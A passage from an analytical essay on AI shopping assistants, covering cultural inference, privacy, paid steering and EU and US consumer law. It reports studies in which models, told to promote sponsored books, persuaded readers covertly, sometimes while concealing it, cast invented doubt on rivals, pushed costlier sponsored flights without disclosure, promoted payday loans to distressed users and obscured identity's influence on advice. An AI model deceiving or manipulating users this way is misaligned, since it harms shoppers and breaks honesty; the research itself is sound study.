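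In that experiment, the prompt stated the person's identity outright. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested several popular chatbots with four American racial groups and found that recommendations followed racial stereotypes whether users revealed their identity deliberately or only hinted at it unintentionally. A shopper who mentions her church or her grandmother's cooking might therefore get different recommendations without asking for them.

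*The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) describes models that guessed shoppers' gender from their purchases and often justified the guesses with stereotypes. The models exaggerated the link between gender and certain kinds of product compared with real purchase data. This comparison is a fair test of stereotyping because a sound guess would use the links at their true strength. Telling the models to avoid bias made them less willing to commit to a guess but didn't fully solve the problem.

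### Privacy and consent

Even if a shopper declines to state her religion, an assistant may guess it without her knowledge, leaving her no chance to refuse. Kantharuban and colleagues found that when users asked, the chatbots obscured identity's influence on their recommendations. The researchers argue that a chatbot should make that influence clear.

A guess about a shopper's culture is often a guess about their religion, ethnicity or where their parents came from. Buying a prayer mat or searching for sweets without gelatine reveals more than most people would tell a shop assistant. A wrong guess can insult someone, but a correct one can do worse harm, for example to a woman who has quietly left her family's faith and shares an account with her brothers.

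An assistant can't avoid some inference, and few shoppers would object when it replies in the language of their question. But a shopper who gives her address for delivery hasn't agreed to being profiled by ethnicity. One workable rule is to let the assistant use a cue for the current purchase but not store the conclusion as a fact about her. OpenAI's rule that a model must keep what users said separate from what it inferred is a step in this direction, but it governs how the model treats a guess, and a shopper may not want the guess stored at all.

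Asking permission before every inference would be tedious. The assistant can instead state its assumption in the reply, as with the fridge for a household of two, so that the shopper can correct it. This isn't consent, though, because the assistant has already made the guess.

### If the assistant declines to guess

A cautious developer might forbid cultural inference altogether. Defenders of inference reply that the assistant would then go back to treating everyone as American, which is also a guess about nationality, and one that ignores the evidence. In Arif and colleagues' tests, naming the country made the models' advice less tilted towards English-speaking customs. An assistant that knows the engineer is in Jakarta but disregards it will send her to the registry, though the developer may think this treats her like everyone else.

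I find this a convincing argument against a total ban but a much weaker defence of guessing at ethnicity, because most of what the assistant needs comes from the place and the occasion. A woman with an Indonesian name who was born in Leeds and is going to a friend's wedding there should get the same advice as anyone else in Leeds. If the assistant tells her about envelopes because of her name, it gives her worse advice and, unlike a generic wrong answer, also reminds her that it treats her as foreign.

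The assistant could also suggest cash and a registry gift side by side, or ask where the wedding is, to avoid either guessing the shopper's culture or relying on a default.

### Stated, inferred and editable settings

Shoppers can state their customs in conversation, the assistant can infer them, or it can store them in settings that shoppers can inspect and change. The studies above didn't test these approaches against each other with real shoppers, so the case for each rests mostly on argument.

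| Source of the information | Where it works best | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in conversation | Unusual wishes, and anything private | The shopper doesn't realise that the custom matters, so she never mentions it |
| Inferred from cues | Practical facts tied to a place, such as voltage or gift customs | It turns into a stereotype that she can't see |
| Editable setting | Purchases that recur | An early mistake survives because she never opens the page |

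What a setting records matters as much as who fills it in. "Indonesian" is a poor entry because nationality predicts little about any one person, as the arithmetic on patience showed. The assistant can act directly on entries such as "no alcohol", "cash at family weddings" and "my mother helps choose the furniture". These also reveal somewhat less than a label such as "Muslim", though anyone who read enough of them could infer the label.

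A single cultural setting suits migrants especially badly. Tao and colleagues' prompt described a person born and living in the same country, which leaves out someone like a Javanese nurse in Ohio, who may want an envelope for her cousin and a registry for a colleague. A setting that changes with the occasion can accommodate both, and it fits Yao and colleagues' finding that people's priorities change with the topic.

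If the sources conflict, what the shopper says now should override the setting, and the setting should override any inference. This order can go wrong on a shared account, because somebody else may have filled in the settings. The father of the young woman who wants the hatchback might have already entered "parents decide on cars", and she would need a way to override it that he can't see.

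## How the answer changes when the assistant is paid to sell

An assistant that knows a family's gift customs can use them to find a suitable present or to sell a more expensive one. Steering means moving a shopper towards a product because someone else gains from the sale. If sellers pay for steering, an assistant can model a culture accurately and still serve the sellers' preferences.

### How assistants earn money from shopping

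OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 with American adults on its free and low-cost plans. By late October, the ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

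The ads are labeled and kept separate from ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI promises that they don't influence those answers. OpenAI's system chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and, depending on the user's settings, past chats. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics, but it doesn't mention weddings. If the engineer once told ChatGPT how her family handles wedding gifts, that detail could affect which ads she sees. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) adds that advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or bid for particular outcomes, so the company has a reason to show ads that people will act on, even if its answers stay neutral.

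In September, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, a format that goes further. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The agent appears to answer questions, recommend products and collect leads, according to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*. It works for the business, so the promise about ChatGPT's answers presumably no longer protects the shopper once she clicks the ad.

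Retailers also put their own assistants inside general chatbots. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI launched in 2025 that let people buy without leaving ChatGPT. Shoppers were about three times as likely to buy when they clicked through to Walmart's website, as Albu (2026) reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Walmart dropped Instant Checkout and put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A person who opens ChatGPT to ask about fridges may therefore end up talking to a retailer's assistant.

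OpenAI returned to payments in November 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a service that lets the company's agents pay for things, with a security check for every purchase. Only American subscribers to the Pro plan can use it so far. According to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), OpenAI initially takes no cut of these purchases, so it earns the same from a cheap kettle as from an expensive one.

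Other companies have made different choices. Anthropic rules out ads in its assistant, Claude, though Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the company's stock-market listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position. Google shows ads with AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites Google's statement that it uses both the question and the generated answer to serve those ads. Amazon made a deal in September that opened ChatGPT's ads to its advertisers, as Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*, but Owen lists Amazon among the merchants that block other companies' shopping agents.

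### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much a paid assistant can influence shoppers' choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

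One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Everyone else talked to one of five models, two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2) and three American (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2). For some people, the assistant put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For the rest, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books. In one version they changed nothing else, in another they added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in a third they also told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

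| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

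The detection score is the share of each participant's guesses about promoted books that were right, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference, but telling the model to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models were about equally persuasive. Labeling the sponsored books lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Persuasion was less effective when the model concealed it, but it still worked far better than a good position on a search page, and hardly anyone noticed it.

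Most people in the persuasion groups didn't notice the assistant's bias. In the group without labels or concealment, 22.3 percent reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had promoted.

The researchers then offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created genuine conviction. That conclusion seems too strong, because in every group most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. The result does show that steered readers valued their choices no less than other readers did.

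After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, about one in seven of the people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book changed their minds. The share was just as large among those who had seen labels throughout. They had known which books were sponsored, but apparently hadn't understood what the assistant was doing to promote them.

The models did much of their selling by adding caveats to unsponsored books or describing them flatly. Both tactics were better predictors than praise of whether a reader chose a sponsored book. Linking a sponsored book to what the reader had said also predicted that choice. The researchers didn't assign these tactics, so the models may have used them more with readers who were already easier to persuade.

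These figures don't measure the effect of ChatGPT's current ads, which sit apart from the answers and so are more like the neutral placement. A sponsored agent is closer to the labelled persuasion, although a person who clicks an ad may be warier. The experiment also involved one short session and cheap, well-liked books, and people may resist more when buying a car.

All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language, so the effect elsewhere could be larger or smaller. When a book was sponsored, the models told readers much more often that other people liked it. The conformity experiments described earlier suggest that this tactic could work better outside the West, and the Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' surveys were more open to AI that influences people. But shoppers who grew up haggling may assume that anyone recommending goods stands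 to gain from the sale.

### Asking for a table

Readers who chose a sponsored book may have lost very little. The loss is clearer in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, by Wu and colleagues, which found that most of the 23 models tested would recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of another. *Just Ask for a Table*, by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), repeated the experiments with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models.

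In the main test, a booking site's assistant helps someone who wants to fly to Mumbai. It can recommend either of two flights with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 or another for $500 to $700. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent by model. The OpenAI models averaged 53 percent. When the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline, the models still brought up the sponsored one in over 40 percent of trials, and they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship in about 70 percent of those cases.

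The problem almost disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The downloadable models then recommended the sponsored flight only 1 percent of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. Presumably, a model is less likely to recommend a $1,300 flight just after listing a similar one for $600.

This defence takes little effort, but a shopper has to know that she needs it. It also works better for flights than for presents, because price is nearly enough to decide between two similar flights. In a table of wedding gifts, the assistant would choose the columns, and a sponsored assistant could list price, size and delivery time without mentioning that the cousin's family would rather have cash.

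A table doesn't help if the product itself is a bad idea. In another test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short, expensive loans. The OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the others did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of the loans as promotion, even a warning. After reading 30 replies, they put the resulting error below 2 percent. That sample is too small to rule out an error of 10 percent, but the rate would still be very high even then. If a poor household in Kalikebo asked a lender's assistant how to afford a wedding gift, the assistant might well sell them a loan.

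### Audits and sellers' tricks

A company can't tell from its sales whether its assistant steers people, because sales also rise when the advice improves. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes an audit for travel sites, which earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. A language model plays a traveller and considers the same trip twice, once after reading a message from an assistant that knows the commission and once after reading a plain list of facts. The audit measures steering as the difference in how often the traveller accepts. A fixed formula makes the final decision, and in the main test the message could change the trip's perceived value by at most 5 percent of the traveller's budget.

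Over 143 pairs, the sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points (11 extra acceptances) with one model as the traveller and by 3.5 points (5 extra) with another. The rate among ordinary customers would probably be lower than the 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions that Liu suggests a company could report, because the audit used only trips that the traveller was close to accepting or refusing. The comparison also mixes the effect of the commission with the effect of any sales language. A message written to satisfy the traveller would be a fairer baseline than a list of facts. Because the travellers are simulated, the audit is better for comparing two versions of an assistant than for estimating how many people either one misleads.

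Small technical choices can also ruin an audit. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the flight test showed a sponsored rate of 4.7 percent instead of the expected 65 or so, because the model judging the replies ran out of space before giving its verdict.

Sellers may be able to steer even an assistant that takes no money. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models by having each choose one of eight products for "a typical person". All else equal, the models avoided products tagged as sponsored but favoured those tagged "Overall Pick" and those in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any given rival by about 3.4 ($e^{1.224}$). A marketplace could sell those positions without paying the assistant's developer anything.

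Sellers could also raise a product's market share, by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, by rewriting its description to suit the models. A seller of hampers could likewise add a claim about local custom, and Arif and colleagues' tests suggest that many models would treat it as true.

### The two groups with a sponsor

The earlier example had 60 shoppers in group X and 40 in group Y. An assistant that gave each group its favourite product scored 8.2 out of ten on average, and one that recommended product Q to everybody scored 6.4. Suppose a company now pays to promote product R, which is worth 5 to a shopper in X and 4 to a shopper in Y, or 4.6 on average. If the assistant steers a share $s$ of each group to R, tailored advice is worth

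$$8.2(1-s) + 4.6s = 8.2 - 3.6s$$

This falls to 6.4 when $s = 0.5$, so an assistant that tailors its advice but steers half its shoppers does no better than an honest one with a single default.

An assistant could plausibly steer half of all shoppers. In the book experiment, 77.6 percent of people using the search page chose an unsponsored book. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 38.8 percentage points, equivalent to moving half of that group. The concealed version moved about a quarter of it.

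But a company that takes money to promote R can do so with or without tailoring. If the assistant recommends Q to everyone and steers the same share to R, the average is $6.4 - 1.8s$. Tailoring is then better by $1.8(1-s)$, and this advantage disappears only when everyone gets R. The objection to tailoring therefore depends on cultural knowledge making steering easier. If the assistant steers a share $s_0$ without that knowledge and $s_1$ with it, tailoring leaves shoppers worse off on average when

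$$s_1 > \frac{1 + s_0}{2}$$

If an assistant already steers half its shoppers, tailoring would do harm on average only if that share rose above 75 percent. If the assistant guesses the shopper's group correctly only 80 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 68 percent.

The average again hides what happens to the smaller group:

| Policy | Group X | Group Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for everyone, half steered to R | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
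| Tailored, half steered to R | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Tailored, three-quarters steered to R | 6.0 | 4.75 | 5.5 |

Tailoring can't improve on Q for group Y, so any extra steering that comes with it leaves them worse off. The shares may also differ between groups. Wu and colleagues found that models pushed the sponsored flight at different rates for richer and poorer users, and Maier and colleagues found the same gap.

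### Whether cultural knowledge helps to sell

Salvi and colleagues didn't vary culture, but their results on personalization give a rough idea of what cultural tailoring might add. Conversations in which the model personalized only the sponsored books were 11.8 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice. If cultural tailoring added that much to the 61.2 percent, the share steered would rise from 50 percent to about 65 percent, below the limit of 75 percent. The 11.8-point difference is a correlation among Americans choosing books, so it is weak evidence about a hamper in Madura.

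We might expect a larger effect because the most successful tactics cast doubt on the alternatives, and an assistant that knows local customs can raise many doubts. It can say that a small hamper might look stingy, or that the groom's aunts will notice second-hand furniture. These remarks are hard to dismiss because they are sometimes true. They may work best on people who only partly know a custom, such as a foreigner marrying into the family or a young man arranging his first funeral.

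However, most shoppers know their own customs better than the assistant does and will notice when it gets one wrong. The models that Zewail and colleagues tested underestimated local moral concerns, and a pitch that does this may fail. This ignorance gives shoppers a little protection. Better cultural training would improve the assistant's advice, but it would also make its pitches more persuasive.

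A researcher could measure $s_0$ and $s_1$ directly by giving each shopper in Jakarta an assistant with or without knowledge of local customs, and with or without a sponsor. If persuasion without cultural knowledge worked as well there as in the United States, tailoring would do harm on average once it raised sponsored choices from about 61 percent to more than 81 percent. Groups of 400, the size Salvi and colleagues used, would easily be large enough to detect that difference.

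### The four views under payment

None of the four views had to deal with a sponsor when the only problem was choosing a default. Their demands on a paid assistant differ considerably:

| Whose preferences | Forbids | Permits | Requires the company to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | Exaggeration and invented doubts about rivals | An honest pitch for a product that meets the shopper's goal | The sponsorship and any fact that would change her decision |
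| The shopper's culture | Turning a custom against the people who hold it | Sponsored goods that the custom already accepts | Which claims about custom come from a seller |
| The individual shopper | Letting payment influence the advice | Subscriptions, and ads kept apart from advice | Any conflict that remains |
| Rules agreed by those affected | Persuasion that shoppers or small sellers could reasonably reject | Limited ads that pay for free access | How payment affects the ranking, to sellers as well as shoppers |

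The universalist's floor rules out most of what the models did in the book experiment. It would be dishonest to bury a good book under invented caveats, and incompetent to recommend the flight at twice the price. But if two books suit a reader equally well, the floor allows the assistant to recommend the sponsored one every time, which wouldn't harm the reader but could ruin the other publisher.

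Pluralism gives the least guidance about assistants that are paid to sell. Its test is whether a recommendation fits local values, and an assistant can pass while always choosing whichever customary gift pays best. A company could also argue that shopkeepers in a given town have always pushed their own goods and that nobody minds. Pluralists who base their view on respect for the shopper's judgment can reply that customers know a shopkeeper is a seller, but only 22.3 percent of readers in the persuasion group noticed any bias in their assistant.

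Pluralists also need people to talk freely about their customs. In a survey of 1,000 American users that Ji and colleagues cite, 27 percent said they would be less willing to use personalization if their assistant introduced ads. If people elsewhere feel the same, assistants that use conversations to target ads will learn less about the cultures they are supposed to follow. Pluralists therefore have a good reason to keep what shoppers say about their customs out of ad targeting.

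The loyalist view is the strictest, because it treats the conflict of interest itself as a breach. In the book experiment, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. This result favours Lange's doubts about disclosure over Erickson's hopes for a line at the top of the reply.

Charging every seller the same rate of commission doesn't help much either. At 5 percent, the assistant's owner earns $67.50 from a $1,350 flight and $30 from a $600 one. A fixed fee per order would remove the reason to favour expensive goods, but the owner would still earn nothing when the engineer puts cash in an envelope instead of buying something. A subscription avoids both problems, if the shopper can afford one.

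This is where contractualists part company with the loyalist. Ji and colleagues model a single company that sells plans of different quality to people who value quality differently. Ads bring in money but make a plan less useful. Without ads, the company refuses to serve people who value the service least, because a good cheap plan would tempt its best customers to switch down. If $\theta$ is the value a person puts on quality, spread evenly from 0 to 1, the company gains from serving someone only when

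$$\theta - (1 - \theta) > 0$$

so it leaves out everyone below one half. Advertising can make it profitable to serve some of them.

In the model, other users lose because plans with some ads get worse, which makes the ad-free plan harder to leave and lets the company charge more for it. In some cases, consumers as a whole do better under a moderate limit on advertising than under no limit or a complete ban. The model assumes a monopoly, and ChatGPT has competitors, so its prices may not follow this pattern. The model still explains why people who can't pay for an assistant, who are probably more common in Pati than in Ohio, could reasonably reject a ban on ads.

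That argument justifies showing ads, but not letting sponsors influence the advice. A shopper could accept a labelled advertisement beside the answer in exchange for free access and still reject an answer that plays down every product except the sponsor's. The batik workshop might object to both, since a factory can outbid it for any advertising space. A contractualist would have to take the workshop's objection seriously, perhaps by reserving some space for small makers.

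### Serving a custom and selling with it

When the engineer asks what to give, the assistant can use the custom to serve her or to sell to her. It could tell her that her cousin's family will expect cash, and roughly how much. Or it could push a sale by saying that her relatives will lose respect for her unless she buys the premium hamper.

Mentioning shame doesn't always cross the line. If the engineer's relatives come from a village like Langkap, an adviser who kept quiet about the sanctions for giving back too little would fail her. A better test is whether the assistant would have said the same thing, with the same emphasis, if nobody had paid. Developers can check this by removing the sponsor from the instructions and comparing the replies, much as Liu does with simulated travellers.

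The comparison will miss some bias, because assistants already favour famous brands without payment. Another useful check is whether the assistant mentions the cheapest way to satisfy the custom. In Langkap, that is whatever the notebook records. A hamper seller would rather leave the obligation vague and hint that a bigger present is always safer, but a bigger present would also add to the newlyweds' debt.

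Funerals are a harder case. Suppose a caterer sponsors the assistant advising a man on his father's funeral feast, and the assistant tells him that the neighbours will talk if he serves only two dishes. This may be true, and an honest uncle might say the same. A universalist could accept the remark if it is accurate and the assistant discloses the sponsorship. A loyalist would object even then, because the caterer profits from the man's fear and he can't know whether the assistant would have said it without the sponsorship.

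One compromise is to let a sponsored assistant explain what a custom requires and what it costs, but not warn that anyone will be disgraced unless the shopper asks. Some people would miss a warning they needed. OpenAI could avoid the problem by keeping ads away from discussions of weddings, funerals and religious occasions, as it already does with health and politics. It would lose some revenue from the purchases that people in places like Kalikebo borrow money to make.

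## Which consumer the law tells sellers to have in mind

If the man planning his father's funeral lives in the European Union, a sponsored warning about what the neighbours will say may be illegal. EU law prohibits sellers from using undue influence to impair a customer's freedom of choice, and a court applying this rule must consider whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune that clouded the customer's judgement. But the same warning may push one mourner into debt and have no effect on another. A court therefore has to judge a sales pitch by its likely effect on an imagined customer, and lawmakers had to decide what that customer is like long before AI shopping assistants existed.

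### The average consumer

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) is the main EU law on sales tactics. It contains one general ban on unfair practices for all member states. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and good faith that customers can expect from an honest trader, and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision he wouldn't otherwise have taken. This consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", and courts must take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Because he is a legal concept rather than a statistical average, judges may work out his typical reaction without statistical evidence.

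In some cases a court has to imagine someone else:

| What the seller does | Whose reaction counts |
|---|---|
| Addresses the general public | The average consumer |
| Aims at a particular group | The average member of that group |
| Foreseeably distorts the choices only of people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity | The average member of the vulnerable group, even if the seller was addressing everyone |

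The test for targeted groups handles culture fairly well. Suppose a shop in The Hague uses an assistant to offer hampers to the city's Indonesian families, and it tells them that most relatives give the large size. A Dutch court should ask how the average member of those families would react, and people who expect their hosts to keep a notebook may feel more pressure than other shoppers would. The test for vulnerable groups probably wouldn't apply, because belonging to a culture is not an infirmity, an age or a kind of credulity. I think this is the right result, since it lets a court accept that people's customs make a pitch work on them without calling them gullible.

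Authorities can also require the shop to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as false if the shop fails to prove it. The shop would therefore need evidence that most relatives give the large hamper. Even if the claim is correct, the Directive prohibits presenting it in a way that deceives.

### A lifting cream in Germany

*Estee Lauder Cosmetics* (2000), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities, shows how local culture can change the result. Lancaster sold a cream called "Monteil Firming Action Lifting Extreme Creme". Its rival Estée Lauder asked a court in Cologne to ban the word "lifting", arguing that buyers would expect results like those of a surgical facelift. By the time the case reached the Court of Justice, the issue had narrowed to whether buyers would expect the firming effect to last. Lancaster replied that no other member state had objected to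 the name, and that a ban would force it to repackage the cream for Germany alone.

Under German case law, a name was misleading if it deceived roughly 10 to 15 percent of consumers. The Court of Justice started from the average consumer, who it thought, at first sight, shouldn't expect lasting results from a cream with "lifting" in its name. But it left the decision to the German court, which had to consider whether social, cultural or linguistic factors gave the word a different meaning for Germans. The German judges could commission a survey and decide what percentage of misled buyers would justify a ban.

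The same name could therefore be lawful in France and misleading in Germany under a single test. The Court treated culture as evidence of what a word conveys to buyers. It didn't ask whether Germans have different ideas about ageing, or whether firming cream is a good purchase by German standards. Universalists treat the envelope in Jakarta in much the same way. The judgment also implies that developers can't establish that an assistant's claims are honest everywhere by testing them only in English.

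### Borrowers who thought they needed insurance

Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered people an insurance policy as they signed for a personal loan. The policy was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan, but Italy's competition authority believed that customers saw the two as one inseparable offer. Psychologists call it framing when the way a choice is presented affects how people understand it. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. It rejected the bank's alternative proposals and fined the bank €4.7 million in 2019, noting that people who ask for loans often need money quickly.

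The bank appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, or someone who reasons imperfectly. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the Court's November 2024 answer a cautious update. The average consumer is only *reasonably* observant, so cognitive biases can impair their decisions. However, the risk of a bias isn't enough to make a practice unfair, because an authority has to establish that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the particular circumstances.

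Offering the loan and the insurance together was therefore not automatically unfair, even without a cooling-off period. According to the headnotes in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), an authority can require such a period once it has established that the practice is unfair, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

Hinrichs and De Hert think this sets a rather high threshold and expect national courts to apply it differently. The threshold does at least discourage authorities from relying on psychological research from other countries. The motive to go along with a group varies between societies, so an experiment on American students can't establish that telling shoppers "most families take the larger one" distorts their choices in Poland. The authority would need Polish evidence. Collecting it costs money, so shoppers in small countries with few researchers may get less protection.

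This evidence should be easier to collect for assistants, because a regulator can test the same assistant on randomly chosen people with and without its sales instructions. Taken at face value, the book experiment implies that at least 63 percent of the people who chose a sponsored book after persuasion (38.8 of every 61.2) would have chosen differently on the search page. This is close to the distortion the Directive describes. A European authority would still have to repeat the experiment with local readers and show that the seller had fallen short of honest practice.

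### The reasonable member of an audience

American law reaches similar results without mentioning culture. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a 1983 policy statement that a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. When a seller targets a specific group, the FTC considers how the practice would affect a reasonable member of that group. Its examples include people with a terminal illness, who may be more easily misled by claims of a cure, and doctors reading a prescription drug advertisement, who know more than the public and so may be harder to mislead.

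The FTC considers a practice deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. But sellers don't have to guard against every odd belief, such as the idea that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The group test can protect people whom a general test would not. Suppose a shop in Los Angeles advertises electric fans in Korean and claims that the timer prevents suffocation. Most Americans would find the claim absurd, so it might not mislead a reasonable member of the general public. But many people in the shop's intended audience may believe it, so the FTC could reasonably treat it as deceptive.

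### An audience of one

Lawmakers wrote these tests for advertisements that many people see in the same form, but an assistant can write a new pitch for every shopper. Taken literally, the test for targeted groups would then apply to a group of one, whose average member is the shopper herself. A court would ask whether the pitch misled her, given what the assistant knew about her.

EU law applies to individual conversations. In a 2015 case, a Hungarian cable company had given one subscriber wrong information about the period his bill covered, and the Court of Justice held that misinforming a single customer can be an unfair practice. But courts have good reason to keep the average consumer as the standard, because without it a shopper who misread a clear sentence could win. A workable compromise would be to imagine a reasonable person with the shopper's language, customs and circumstances,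 as far as the seller's system had this information.

Personal messages also make it harder to say what share of people a claim misleads. Suppose 100 of a shop's 1,000 customers would take "lifting" to mean a permanent result. If the word is on the jar, it misleads 10 percent of them. An assistant that has learned who is likely to believe the claim might send it to only 120 customers and mislead 60. That is 6 percent of the shop's customers, which is below the old German threshold, but half of those who received the claim. The Directive concerns the consumer whom a practice "reaches" or to whom the seller addresses it, so the 120 are the right people to count. A regulator who surveyed all the customers could easily miss the problem.

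If the assistant also places the order, the shopper may never see the seller's claims. The legal scholar Christoph Busch argues that consumer law has to work when machines carry out transactions, as Tamim (2025) reports in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI*. Some of the models that Allouah and colleagues tested strongly favoured products in the top row. Because the assistant is the one reading the page, a court would do better to ask whether the arrangement made a typical assistant buy something its user wouldn't have wanted than to ask how the average consumer would react to it.

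### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has two bans that could apply to shopping assistants, both in force since February 2025. One covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

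The Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include culture, but its preamble mentions ethnic and religious minorities as people whose social situation may make them easier to exploit. The ban on exploiting vulnerability might apply if an assistant in The Hague used Javanese wedding obligations to push an Indonesian family into a ruinous purchase. It probably wouldn't apply if the assistant used Dutch birthday customs to do the same to a prosperous Dutch family, because the ban depends on the group's position in society, not the strength of its customs.

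The ban on manipulative techniques protects both families. Inventing an aunt's disapproval could well be manipulation, but truthfully telling a shopper that her relatives will expect a present is not. True warnings that the assistant gives only to increase sales, such as the caterer's, are harder to judge.

Under the AI Act, an overpriced hamper would rarely count as significant harm, though a loan that a household can't repay might. The Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate over time and that lawful, ordinary advertising is not in itself manipulative. The Act also covers harm to other people, so a larger debt left to newlyweds could count, whereas the Directive protects consumers' economic interests. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the AI Act and several other EU digital laws as narrow by design. The Directive remains the more useful protection because most steering costs each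 shopper a few euros.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the Directive and its 27 national versions with one regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission aims to reduce differences in how countries interpret the law. The regulation would keep the general ban on unfair practices. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, so the 2005 rules still apply.

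Consumer and industry groups had already disagreed about whether the new law should redefine the average consumer. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, asked the EU to update the definition. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, had warned that changing it would upset settled law. The Commission kept the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers but changed who counts as vulnerable. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the new wording covers disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair a person's judgement. The bereaved man could therefore qualify as vulnerable, whatever his culture.

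*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) finds the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers harder to defend. Anyone may be easier to influence when tired, lonely or short of money, and companies can watch for these moments. This criticism applies especially to assistants, because shoppers often tell them about such things.

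For culture, the most important change may be a ban on targeting advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, which under EU data protection law includes ethnic origin and religious belief. Online platforms already face a similar rule, and the proposal would extend it to other traders. A shop couldn't use such profiling to aim hamper advertisements at Muslim or Javanese customers, but it could probably show the advertisements to anyone who asked about a wedding in Jakarta. This largely matches the earlier distinction between using a place or an occasion and guessing a shopper's ethnicity.

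The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertisements that exploit vulnerabilities, but this article doesn't include one, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That leaves a gap, because a system might learn which shoppers fear looking stingy without recording anybody's religion or origin. The proposal's general ban on manipulative interfaces could still cover some uses of that knowledge.

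The proposal also includes rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether it would protect consumers well in this area. If the proposal becomes law unchanged, it will apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

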